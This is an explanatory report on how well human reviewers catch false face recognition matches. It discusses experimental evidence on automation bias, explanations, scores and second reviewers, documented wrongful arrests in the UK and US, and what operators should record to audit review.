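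The researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs of different people from each band for each algorithm, with one substitution, so reviewers faced the hardest cases. They added the three lowest-scoring pairs of the same person above the strictest threshold. Each of the 801 volunteers judged 12 pairs from one algorithm on a seven-point scale, from certain the people were different to certain they were the same. The volunteers had no training in comparing faces and no time limit, and they didn't see the algorithm's score or decision. The researchers counted "I am not sure" as "different".

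The table shows how often reviewers wrongly accepted a false match. The rates for single algorithms and for the middle band follow from the sensitivity and bias figures in the paper.

| Algorithm | Lowest band (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000) | Middle band (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000) | Top band (1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| B | 7% | 11% | 24% |
| C | 11% | 11% | 29% |
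| D | 10% | 10% | 17% |
| All four | 8.5% | 10% | 21% |

Reviewers accepted only 67% of the genuine pairs. A measure called sensitivity combines the two kinds of error:

d′ = z(share of genuine pairs accepted) − z(share of false matches accepted),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Guesswork gives 0. Sensitivity was 1.81 in the lowest band and 1.24 in the top one, so reviewers could still tell the pairs apart, but less well.

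In the data from Edakoth and colleagues, detection fell from 91.5% to 79% at the strictest setting, and the share of errors that reviewers missed more than doubled. In their discussion, they incorrectly write that detection rates "dropped by more than half".

They also warn that strict thresholds increase the risk in uses such as law enforcement. Reviewers are more likely to accept each false match they see under a strict threshold, but they see far fewer of them. A million comparisons between different people produce about 1,000 false matches at a false match rate of one in 1,000, and reviewers with the error rates above would accept just under 90. At a rate of one in 100,000, there are ten false matches, and reviewers would accept two or three. A strict threshold therefore still protects more people, but an operator can't assume that reviewers will catch the few errors that remain.

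The almost twofold difference between algorithms in the top band is a good reason to test reviewers on a product's own false matches before buying it. However, each algorithm's figure in each band is based on just three pairs of faces, so a different three might change the algorithms' ranking.

### What review does to 1,000 matches

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 matches, of which 50 are false, and perform as they did in the top band.

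| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 false matches | About 10 | About 40 |
| 950 genuine matches | About 636 | About 314 |

Review cuts the share of false matches among those accepted from 5% to 1.6%. But almost nine in ten rejections are wrong.

Whether review is worthwhile depends on the costs. Under the earlier figures, acting on a false match costs 100 units, rejecting a genuine one costs 20 and each review costs 2. Acting on all 1,000 matches would cost 5,000 units, and reviewing them would cost about 9,300, mostly because of wrongful rejections. At these costs, review would be worthwhile only if more than about 10% of matches were false. If a false match leads to a wrongful arrest that costs 1,000 units, the totals become 50,000 without review and about 19,000 with it. A site can also reduce the harm of wrongful rejections by treating a rejection as a request for a better photograph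 or a more skilled reviewer.

This illustration doesn't predict what would happen at a real site. The 67% acceptance rate comes from only six genuine pairs, chosen because their scores were low for genuine pairs, so reviewers would probably accept typical genuine pairs more often. Each volunteer also saw nine false pairs and three genuine ones, which may have encouraged them to answer "different".

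Other features of the experiment probably made the task easier than real work. The photographs were sharp and evenly lit, and the researchers removed twins. The database was also too small to supply enough strangers who score above the one-in-a-million threshold, and those cases would presumably be even harder.

In practice, false matches are usually rare, which may make people miss more of them. Mueller and colleagues describe an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed about 25% of mismatched pairs when 50% of the pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when only 10% were. Other studies have found no such drop in accuracy, including an experiment in Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*. But that experiment's two blocks with rare mismatches contained only four and two mismatched pairs, so the result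 depended heavily on which faces the researchers chose.

### How the machine's answer affects judgement

White and colleagues (2015) measured error rates among users of face recognition software. In ordinary use, reviewers often know what the algorithm decided. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, labelled pairs of faces on screen as the same person, different people or unresolved. Accuracy fell when the label was wrong, and people used the labels even when told to ignore them.

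Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, found that an algorithm's verdict shifted people's certainty towards that verdict. People said they trusted the algorithm more than they trusted another person, but advice from either had a similar effect on their accuracy.

More recent experiments use algorithms that are usually right, as modern ones are. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people to judge each pair of faces without help, then showed them the algorithm's verdict and asked for a final answer. The participants knew the algorithm was right 92.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, well below what they would have achieved by always following it.

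When the algorithm was wrong about a pair of faces, people became less accurate after seeing its answer, because many abandoned a correct judgement. They did so in 33% of cases where they had been guessing and about 7% where they had been certain. The researchers compared the same people's answers about the same faces before and after the advice, so this is good evidence that the advice caused the errors.

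The January 2026 study by Kokje and colleagues also found that people were less accurate when the algorithm was wrong. But it used the algorithm's real mistakes, and the faces the algorithm got wrong may have been harder for people too.

People sometimes accept wrong advice from an algorithm and reject correct advice. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) describes five earlier experiments in which both mistakes kept people's accuracy below the algorithm's. In the paper's own study, people who trusted automation more gained more from its help. This is expected when the algorithm is accurate, and it doesn't mean that more trust would help people catch false matches. Hua and colleagues note that people working with automated aids have also done worse than the aid alone in luggage screening and medical image search.

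Candidate lists can also bias reviewers. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), participants compared an unknown offender with three presumably innocent candidates. Researchers randomly assigned the candidates similarity levels in one task and criminal histories in another. Participants thought a candidate looked more like the offender when told that the system had found a high similarity or that the candidate had committed similar crimes. In the similarity task 74% picked an innocent person, and in the criminal history task 57% did. These figures include mistakes people would have made anyway, so they don't measure the size of the bias.

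### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

An explanation might help a reviewer notice that a match is wrong, or it might make the match more convincing. Research in other fields has found both. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, summarise the results:

- Performance improved with explanations in work by Gaube and colleagues and by Senoner and colleagues.
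- Explanations made no difference in a personnel selection task studied by Cecil and colleagues, or in financial decisions studied by Bertrand and colleagues.
- People accepted more wrong advice when it came with explanations in work by Jacobs and colleagues, who studied clinicians choosing antidepressants, and by Schemmer and colleagues.

The difference probably depends partly on whether people can check the explanation. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues found that explanations based on features reduced over-reliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. A reviewer with clear photographs can check an explanation that one man has an attached earlobe and the other doesn't. An explanation that the "overall facial structure is consistent" gives the reviewer little to check, and the reviewer may take it as further support for the match.

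The length and timing of an explanation may also matter. Kokje and colleagues cite research suggesting that simple explanations can help while complex ones may increase over-reliance. In a study of food choices, Buçinca and colleagues reduced over-reliance with methods that made people think before they saw the advice or explanation. One method showed explanations only on request, but the researchers reported its results together with those of other methods. When Papenkordt tested explanations on request in an object classification task, people rejected correct advice less often but accepted wrong advice just as often.

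These findings give little reason to expect that a heat map would help with the hardest false matches, where the two faces are similar and an untrained reviewer may not know which small differences matter. This is an inference from other tasks, though, because there seems to be no published experiment on whether saliency maps or written explanations help people catch false face matches. Kokje and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that user studies of such explanations in face recognition had been lacking.

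In the closest experiment, *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022) asked non-experts to decide whether images showed real or computer-generated people. The participants first worked alone and then received the model's verdict, a saliency map or both. They did better with the verdict than with the map. Spotting a generated image is a different skill from comparing two people, so the result is only a reason not to assume that maps help.

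User feedback can't show whether explanations help reviewers catch errors either, since a reviewer can find an explanation clear and still accept a false match because of it. Most participants in *Found in Translation* said its explanations of face comparisons were clear, and those with technical backgrounds were more satisfied than the others.

### Whether to show the similarity score

Researchers have tested a simpler kind of information, the similarity score, several times with face reviewers. In the January 2026 study, Kokje and colleagues showed 75 people the algorithm's verdict, with or without a score. The score raised overall accuracy by about one percentage point, and all of that gain came when the algorithm was right. It did not help people reject wrong advice.

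Mueller and colleagues found a different benefit of showing an algorithm's score. People judged 160 pairs of faces, 10% of them mismatched, with help from an algorithm that made no mistakes on the set. One group saw its score and the other saw only "match" or "mismatch". The two groups were equally good at telling matched pairs from mismatched ones, but those who saw only the verdict became more inclined to answer "match" and so made more errors on the mismatched pairs.

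The score also affected people's confidence. Those who saw it changed their confidence less when it was close to the threshold, while those who saw only the verdict changed theirs by about the same amount regardless of how close the score was. Showing only the word "match" therefore withholds information that reviewers can use. But because the algorithm was never wrong, the experiment didn't test whether seeing a score would help people catch the algorithm's mistakes.

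If a screen shows the algorithm's answer at all, it should therefore include the score and threshold. Mueller and colleagues rescaled their scores so that the threshold was always 0.5, assuming this would be easier to understand. A real product could do the same, although nobody has checked that assumption.

### Judging before seeing the answer

Asking reviewers for their judgement first seems sensible, because they can't copy an answer they haven't seen. Kokje and colleagues tested this with 86 people and an algorithm that was right 92.5% of the time. In one condition, people saw the algorithm's verdict alongside the faces. In another, they judged the faces first, and if the algorithm disagreed, they saw its verdict and answered again. The table shows the results as errors per 1,000 decisions.

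| Type of error | Verdict shown with the faces | Judge first, verdict shown only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct verdict | 56 | 40 |
| Accepted a wrong verdict after seeing it | 21 | 9 |
| Made the algorithm's mistake independently, so saw no verdict | Not applicable | 19 |
| Total | 77 | 68 |

The algorithm alone would have made 75 errors. When its verdict appeared with the faces, people corrected 54 of these and added 56 of their own. When people judged the faces before seeing the verdict, the total number of errors was slightly lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

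The third row shows a weakness in the design. The screen ended the review whenever the person and the algorithm agreed, even if both were wrong. As a result, more of the algorithm's mistakes went uncorrected when people judged first (28 per 1,000, compared with 21). There were only nine such pairs of faces, so the size of this difference is uncertain. Kokje and colleagues suggest delaying advice in high-risk settings such as passport control, where scepticism matters more. Their results support this only if the site has another way to catch shared mistakes, such as a second look at small or blurred faces even when the person and the algorithm agree.

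Letting people choose when to see the verdict didn't solve the problem. In another of the experiments, 80 people given this choice asked for the verdict on about 27% of pairs, when they were unsure. They then tended to follow it, whether it was right or wrong, and overall they did no better than when the verdict was always visible.

If a real review queue contains only matches, the reviewer knows the algorithm's result before looking at the faces, even when the screen hides the score. An operator who wants an independent judgement would have to mix in some pairs that the algorithm rejected. Adding one such pair for every four matches would increase the work by 25%.

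A reasonable screen for a serious decision would work in this order:

1. Show both original photographs at full size, without the score, the candidate's rank or any criminal history.
2. Ask the reviewer to rate how certain they are that the photographs show the same person or different people, with "not sure" as an option, and save the answer.
3. Reveal the score, the threshold and any warning about image quality.
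4. Let the reviewer change the answer, but keep the original and ask for a reason.
5. Send the case to another reviewer if the person and the algorithm disagree, or if the image quality is poor.

For a candidate list, the screen should also show the faces in random order. Nobody appears to have tested this whole sequence. It would be slower than showing everything at once, and the extra time may not be worth it at a low-risk door with a queue.

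### A second reviewer

The EU's two-person rule is based on the assumption that a second reviewer catches mistakes the first one missed. If both people must accept a match before anyone acts on it, and their errors are unrelated, the 21% error rate in the top band falls to about 4%. In the earlier example, both reviewers would accept only about two of the 50 false matches. But at least one of them would reject about 520 of the 950 genuine matches, because each person accepts only 67% of them.

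The reviewers' errors are probably related, because the same lookalikes fool different people. Mueller and colleagues asked three separate groups to rate the same mismatched pairs, and the groups' average ratings correlated at about 0.9. A second reviewer will therefore catch fewer false matches than the calculation suggests, even without seeing the first reviewer's answer.

Another option is to combine the two judgements instead of requiring both people to agree. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, used ratings from 73 people who had compared 84 pairs of faces. The group included forensic examiners, students and untrained people interested in face identification. The researchers averaged the ratings of every pair of people and checked whether the average was more accurate than the better person's own ratings.

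One study found that averaging two people's ratings works best when both are about equally accurate. If one is much worse, the average can be less accurate than the better person's rating alone, so a manager who pairs a skilled reviewer with a weak one may make the result worse.

The same applied when they averaged a person's rating with the algorithm's. The ratings ran from 1 (sure the faces match) to 5 (sure they don't), so the researchers first converted the algorithm's measure of difference, *s*, to that scale:

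converted score = 1 + 4 × (s − smallest s) / (largest s − smallest s)

If *s* is a quarter of the way from the smallest value to the largest, the converted score is 2. When a reviewer gives the same pair a 5, the average is 3.5, which leans towards "different".

The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Averaging a person's ratings with the algorithm's generally improved accuracy if the person's own accuracy was no more than 0.092 below the algorithm's. For example, adding the ratings of someone with an accuracy of 0.855 could improve on an algorithm with 0.947. When the researchers averaged the algorithm's ratings only with those of people within that margin, and used the algorithm alone in place of everyone else, the average accuracy was 0.969.

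The cut-off of 0.092 came from the same data used to measure the benefit, so a new group might gain less. A second test gave the same general pattern but a wider margin.

Averaging shows that people who are less accurate than an algorithm can still contribute useful information. But the method requires independent ratings and knowledge of how accurate each reviewer at the site is on similar images. The average is also only another score, so where the law requires a person to decide, someone still has to examine the case and take responsibility for the answer.

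### Evidence against the match

A screen that highlights only similar features gives the reviewer reasons to accept the match. It could also show differences, for example by placing the ears side by side or enlarging a mole that is visible in only one photograph. None of the face-matching experiments above tested a screen that also showed differences.

Some indirect evidence supports the idea. Edakoth and colleagues cite research in which inexperienced people matched faces more accurately when told to focus on specific features. They also describe how forensic examiners learn to compare individual features instead of relying on an overall impression. A screen could similarly prompt the reviewer to check the ears, the hairline and any scars before answering.

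But differences can mislead reviewers, as the "dissimilar" areas on saliency maps do. The untrained reviewers in the October 2026 experiment already rejected a third of the genuine pairs, and a list of every difference could lead them to reject more. The screen should favour features that rarely change, and warn when a blurred image or a different camera angle could explain a difference. Before adopting such a screen, an operator should test it on both false and genuine matches, because reviewers who reject more false matches might just be rejecting more matches overall.

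### Time for each case

Hua and colleagues showed each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Final accuracy, after people had seen the algorithm's answer, was 77.6%, 79.3% and 79.8% respectively. The differences are small because people with less time, who were less accurate at first, gained more from the algorithm's help.

This wouldn't help when the algorithm is wrong. On those pairs, seeing its answer reduced accuracy by 44% of its initial level after two seconds and by 31% after ten. The algorithm gave only two wrong answers in each time condition, and the difference was not statistically significant. Even so, a site that uses reviewers to catch the algorithm's mistakes shouldn't take overall accuracy as evidence that two seconds is enough.

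Ten seconds may not be enough either. In earlier research cited in the study, both novices and professional examiners were less accurate with two seconds than with 30. Yet people with no time limit usually answer after five or six seconds, so removing the limit may not help much unless the screen shows them something specific to compare. It is also unclear how much several minutes with a difficult pair would help an untrained reviewer.

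Longer checks also limit how many matches each reviewer can handle, so sending fewer to review may be better than rushing all of them.

### Training and choosing reviewers

Forensic facial examiners, who compare faces professionally, and "super-recognisers", who have an exceptional natural ability, are both much better at matching faces than most people. According to Kokje and colleagues, a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues achieved perfect accuracy by combining the judgements of one examiner and one algorithm. Edakoth and colleagues expect trained examiners to catch more than the roughly 80% of false matches that their volunteers caught in the top band, but didn't test any. An organisation that relies on examiners should measure how they perform on the hardest errors its own algorithm makes.

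Experience alone is a poor substitute for this skill. Mueller and colleagues cite one study in which German passport officers outperformed novices, but longer-serving officers tended to do worse than newer ones. The officers' initial training may have helped and then worn off, although the study can't establish this.

Edakoth and colleagues cite research showing that some training methods improve accuracy more than others, so a certificate of attendance is weak evidence that someone can recognise a false match. Teaching reviewers to compare specific features has better support than telling them to be careful.

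People also differ in natural ability, so an organisation should test reviewers before assigning them difficult cases. In Mueller and colleagues' study, people who were more accurate on their own also made better use of the algorithm's advice. People's estimates of their own accuracy were only weakly related to how well they did, so asking reviewers how good they are won't identify the best ones. The test should use photographs like those at the site and include both lookalikes and difficult genuine pairs. Without the genuine pairs, a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting every match.

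## How human review has failed in use

A face-matching experiment ends when the reviewer gives an answer, but in real use somebody then acts on that answer. Several of the best-documented failures happened at that stage. In other cases, a reviewer accepted a wrong match, or nobody looked for further evidence. Where a case went wrong matters because a better explanation can help only if the person making the mistake would have seen and used it.

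### What inspectors found in British police forces

In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales published a report on retrospective facial recognition searches, which police run on stored images. Inspectors had visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency that spring. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes their main findings. Experienced investigators generally knew that they had to corroborate a match, but less experienced ones often understood this less well. Some did not know that a match is intelligence (a lead to follow up), not evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied on a match so heavily that they took inappropriate action.

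According to Biometric Update, less experienced investigators are more likely to request searches, but most of the guidance and training goes to the operators who run them. The investigators who request the most searches may therefore understand them least. An operator can check a match carefully and then pass it to an investigator who mistakes it for proof.

Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that users had uploaded blurred images and images with several faces for facial recognition searches. Explaining a result afterwards cannot restore detail missing from the image, but a quality check could reject such images before the search runs.

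At the same time, the Home Office published a survey of 779 users of the Police National Database. A facial recognition match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of respondents thought it did or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users took part, and if they were more interested in the subject than the rest, the true figures are worse.

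A simple explanation attached to the result could help. It could state that the result is only a lead and list what the investigator must check before an arrest. Writing it requires no knowledge of how the neural network works.

Police forces are supposed to audit 1% of their search records, but most could not show that they had, according to figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council.

| Audit result | Forces in England and Wales |
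|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than the required number | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

Nobody could tell from the other 31 forces' audits whether those forces made worse decisions. Big Brother Watch adds that when forces don't record how they use the searches, a person could become a suspect with no documented reason.

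HMICFRS made 16 recommendations. It said every force should have a policy by the middle of 2027, and the Home Office should have a national system running by the end of that year, with mandatory training. Amanda Blakeman, who leads on the database for the police chiefs, replied that work was already under way and that investigators must carry out further checks before acting on a match. HMICFRS also describes the searches as a valuable and proportionate tool when officers use them appropriately.

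The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, had already found similar weaknesses. It audited five police forces, and Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that they complied better when using live cameras than when running retrospective searches. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) calls for routine bias testing and better staff training. A further ICO report, published in August 2026, asks for clear senior oversight of staff who use facial recognition, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

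These audits examined compliance with data protection law and did not measure how many false matches reviewers caught. After the ICO audited South Wales and Gwent, the police replied that live facial recognition had never led to a wrongful arrest in South Wales and had produced no false alerts for several years. Computer Weekly points out that the ICO's published summary gave few details of what the forces needed to fix, so outsiders cannot use it to check such claims.

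### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

On 8 January 2026, two Hampshire officers arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton. Thames Valley Police suspected him of a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that he had never visited Milton Keynes and that police held him for nearly ten hours. According to Prospect's *The rise of facial recognition policing*, Choudhury saw the suspect's picture during his interview and asked whether it looked anything like him, and the officers laughed at the lack of resemblance.

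The police had Choudhury's photograph because of an arrest in 2021, after someone assaulted him on a night out. Attack of the Fanboy's *AI facial recognition technology wrongly targets innocent citizen* reports that they later deleted his DNA but not the picture. Inspectors found that searches still covered some custody images that forces should have deleted, though it is unclear whether his was one of them.

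In this case a person did review the match. Thames Valley Police says the arrest followed the investigating officers' "own visual assessment" and that the technology "did not determine the arrest". But the force also wrote to Choudhury that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". Both statements can be true, because the software chose the face that the officers then judged to be a match. Their agreement is weak support for the arrest, since people who know that a system has found a match are more likely to see one.

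Choudhury says the suspect looked about ten years younger than him and had lighter skin, a bigger nose and no facial hair. If so, the differences were visible in the photographs, and officers might have rejected the match if they had been required to list them on screen. This is a guess, because it is not known what the officers saw (a single face or a ranked list, for example) or how long they looked. Checking his alibi before arresting him would have been more reliable, since he says he had plenty of evidence that he was at work.

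The force apologised for the distress but maintains that Alvi Choudhury's arrest was lawful. Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software* sets out his claim for damages, which alleges false imprisonment and breaches of data protection, human rights and equality law. *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, by his solicitor, Gould (2026), quotes the association of police and crime commissioners on the bias in the database software. The association had found no evidence of harm in any individual case, and called this "more by luck than design".

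### Angela Lipps and the evidence nobody checked

In spring 2025 a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in Fargo, North Dakota. Facial recognition software linked the surveillance footage to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. Tom's Hardware's *Facial recognition is jailing the wrong people* reports that a detective compared the footage with her driving licence and social media photographs, and concluded from her face, build and hair that she was the thief. Nobody from the police department contacted her before her arrest.

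PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months* gives most of the later dates.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 July | US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee |
| About 30 October | North Dakota officers collected her after 108 days in a Tennessee jail |
| 5 December | The Fargo detective learned that she was in custody in North Dakota |
| 19 December | Her lawyer approved an interview |
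| 23 December | Police, prosecutors and a judge agreed to dismiss the charges |
| 24 December | The jail released her |

She spent 163 days in custody. Her lawyer said her bank records, which took five minutes to review, showed that she was more than 1,200 miles from Fargo when the fraud took place. The dismissal was without prejudice, so prosecutors could charge her again.

The detective's review added little, because it relied on the same resemblance that the software had found. More photographs of Lipps could show only that she looked like the woman in the footage. A warning about the match might have made the detective more cautious, but an explanation of the software's output could not have shown where Lipps was in April and May. The bank records could have shown this, and the police could have looked for them before asking for a warrant.

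Communication also failed after the arrest, and the detective did not know for more than a month that Lipps had arrived in North Dakota. If the jail's record had triggered an automatic alert to the detective, a second look at the evidence could have begun in October, or even in July.

The police first said they had used the right safeguards. They then acknowledged "a few errors" without directly apologising, according to Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*. The police chief, Dave Zibolski, apologised on 24 March 2026, MPR News reports in *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). He had learned only the week before that the match came from a neighbouring department's AI software, not a state database, and he announced new rules on using facial recognition. The title of a Reason article published six days later, *Fargo Police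 Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026), suggests that the apology did not satisfy everyone. FindLaw reports that Lipps lost her home, car and dog while in jail. It also reports that Zibolski maintains the charges rested on more than the match.

Fargo's failure to find independent evidence is common. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* summarises a Washington Post investigation of American police departments. Of 40 departments that shared records of arrests, 23 gave enough detail to show whether officers had corroborated the match. Fifteen of those 23 had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. One such arrest was enough to include a department in the 15, so the count doesn't show what share of arrests lacked evidence. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* lists known cases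 across the country, including Lipps's.

### Jalil Richardson and the 85% match

In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, discovered that a car he had just bought was stolen. TheGrio (2026) reports that investigators had surveillance footage and details from the seller's fake Georgia identity card. Facial recognition software led them to Jalil Richardson, who lived about 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and says he had never been to Florida. According to Atlanta Black Star, he spent a month in a North Carolina jail and another 50 days in Jacksonville.

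Prosecutors told Action News Jax that an 85% facial recognition match and two eyewitness identifications were enough for probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. They later dropped the charges. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office says facial recognition was only one part of its investigation.

The 85% figure needed a better explanation. A similarity score isn't the probability that a match is correct, but a detective or prosecutor could easily read this one as an 85% chance that Richardson was the seller, and TheGrio describes it as the software's accuracy in identifying him. If one stranger in a million would score as high as Richardson did, a search of ten million people would return about ten innocent people at that score or above. Showing the expected number of innocent matches beside the score would have made the match look much weaker.

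It might not have prevented the arrest, because the two witnesses would still have identified him. But if they picked him from photographs after the software had made him a suspect, their evidence was also much weaker than it looked.

### Why a line-up does not confirm a match

A photo line-up normally places one suspect among several fillers, people whom the police know to be innocent. It works as a test only if an innocent suspect stands out no more than the fillers do. A suspect found by facial recognition does stand out, because the software chose him from perhaps millions of faces for his resemblance to the person on camera, while police usually choose fillers to fit a general description, such as a man in his thirties with a short beard. Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies mistaken identifications, says witnesses are highly likely to pick such a lookalike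 even when he is innocent.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that before the line-up there is a 50% chance that the suspect is guilty, and that a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent suspect only 5% of the time, a pick makes guilt 12 times as likely relative to innocence:

60% / 5% = 12.

If the innocent suspect is a close lookalike whom the witness would pick 40% of the time, the same sum gives only 1.5.

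| Type of suspect | How often a witness picks him if innocent | Chance of guilt after one witness picks him | After two witnesses pick him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 92% | 99% |
| Close lookalike | 40% | 60% | 69% |

Even the last figure overstates the strength of the evidence, because it is calculated as if the two witnesses' mistakes were unrelated. A lookalike who fools one witness is likely to fool the other. In Richardson's case, the prosecutors' three pieces of evidence could therefore all have rested largely on the same resemblance.

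Evidence is independent of the match if it would exist whether or not the suspect resembled the person on camera. Examples include the suspect's phone location, a fingerprint on the car, and a description of the seller's height or accent that a witness gave before the search. Detroit's settlement, described earlier, bars police from seeking a warrant based only on a match and a tainted line-up, but few other departments seem to have such a rule.

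### Shaun Thompson and a live alert

On 23 February 2024 a Metropolitan Police camera near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to a watchlist photograph of his brother. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), officers stopped him, questioned him and asked him to prove his identity. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened him with arrest.

The software made the first mistake, which was hard to catch on screen. Brothers can share the features that a face network uses, so an accurate explanation of the match might have made the officers more confident in it. If the watchlist entry had noted that the wanted man had a brother of similar age and appearance, officers might have approached Thompson with more doubt. It is unclear whether the police knew about the brother beforehand.

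The more avoidable failure came during the stop. An officer on the street has far more information than the camera did and can check a name or a document. Thompson's account of the threat suggests that the officers gave the alert too much weight and left him to disprove it. A clear rule on when to end a stop would have helped more than a clearer alert.

On 21 April 2026, the High Court dismissed a claim that Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, had brought against the Metropolitan Police. The police called the judgment "a significant and important victory for public safety" (Biometric Update, *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*). The claimants were set to appeal, according to Starkey (2026) in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*.

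The claimants challenged a policy that the force adopted in September 2024, more than six months after Thompson's stop, so the ruling is not a finding that the police handled the stop well. The court found that the policy limited officers' discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to put on watchlists. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached the public sector equality duty. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered.

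### The right alert and the wrong shopper

An alert can be correct and still lead staff to the wrong person. In early 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket in south London told a customer, Warren Rajah, to leave, according to the Guardian. The shop used Facewatch, a system that alerts staff when someone on a list of suspected offenders walks in. Facewatch confirmed that Rajah was not in its database. Sainsbury's apologised and said that the technology had worked but staff had approached the wrong person.

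A better alert might well have changed the result in this case. To find someone in a busy shop, staff need a recent full-length picture that shows the person's clothes, along with the time and the entrance. A close crop of the face is useful for checking a match but poor for finding someone among the shelves. The staff may have had a good picture and still made the mistake, since it is unclear what was on their screen.

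Such mistakes could become more serious. Stan (2026) reports in *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* that Facewatch will soon notify police roughly four seconds after a flagged person enters a shop. If shop staff then point out the wrong customer, officers may stop that customer because of a correct alert about someone else.

### The crisp packet at Kenwood High School

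On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Software that scans the school's cameras for guns raised an alert because of the crisp packet he had been holding. Armed police handcuffed and searched him and found no weapon.

At least two groups of people had looked at the image first. Omnilert, the software's supplier, told the BBC that its review team verified the detection and passed it to the school district's safety team within seconds. The safety team decided there was no weapon and cancelled the alert. In a letter to families, the principal wrote that she had reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support. She had not realised the safety team had cancelled the alert.

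The first review failed because Omnilert's staff let a false alarm through. The second review worked, but its result did not reach the person deciding whether to involve the police. A better explanation of the detection might have helped Omnilert's reviewers, but it would not have helped the safety team, who had already reached the right answer.

The principal needed to know the alert's current status. The cancellation should have replaced the original alert on every screen that had shown it, and the school's officer should have had to check the status before calling for armed support. If officers were already on their way, someone should have told them about the cancellation.

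Omnilert said it regretted the incident but that the process had "functioned as intended", because the software is meant to prompt a rapid human check. The district's superintendent also said the program had done what it was supposed to do, and the county police said their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had. The software did produce an alert for people to examine, as intended. But a school buys the whole process, and in this case armed officers were sent to a boy with a packet of crisps after a reviewer had correctly rejected the alert.

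### Reviews that stopped an error

The safety team's decision at Kenwood is one of the few documented cases in which a reviewer recognised a false alarm, though it didn't protect Allen. Officers in London probably also compared the faces and rejected some of the four false alerts that didn't lead to a stop, but they may have lost the other people flagged in the crowd.

When officers discover a mistake only by talking to the person, as they did in Western Australia, they can prevent an arrest, but they have already stopped an innocent person.

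Successful reviews are also much less likely to become public than failed ones. When an investigator looks at a candidate list and rejects every face, nobody is arrested, nobody sues, and the police force may keep no record of the decision. Most of the known failures came to light because the people affected complained or went to a lawyer or a journalist. These cases show how review can go wrong, but the failure rate can't be estimated from them.

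## Measuring whether review works after deployment

An operator can't tell from an ordinary log how often review fails, because a reviewer who compares two faces carefully usually leaves the same entry as one who clicks "accept" without looking. To distinguish them, the operator needs more detailed records of ordinary cases and some cases with known answers.

### What to record for each case

| Record | Reason |
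|---|---|
| The output, with the original images or clip and the software version | An auditor can repeat the check |
| The score, and the threshold at the time | Shows whether reviewers miss more errors at high scores |
| Why the case reached the reviewer (the review rule, a random sample or a planted test) | Test cases would distort the figures for ordinary ones |
| The explanation exactly as it appeared on screen | Software may produce a different one later |
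| The reviewer's judgement before and after seeing the explanation | Shows which way the reviewer moved |
| The time taken | Helps to find rushed decisions |
| The action that followed | Reveals rejections that stopped nothing, as at Kenwood High School |
| The eventual truth, and how someone established it | Without it, nobody can calculate an error rate |

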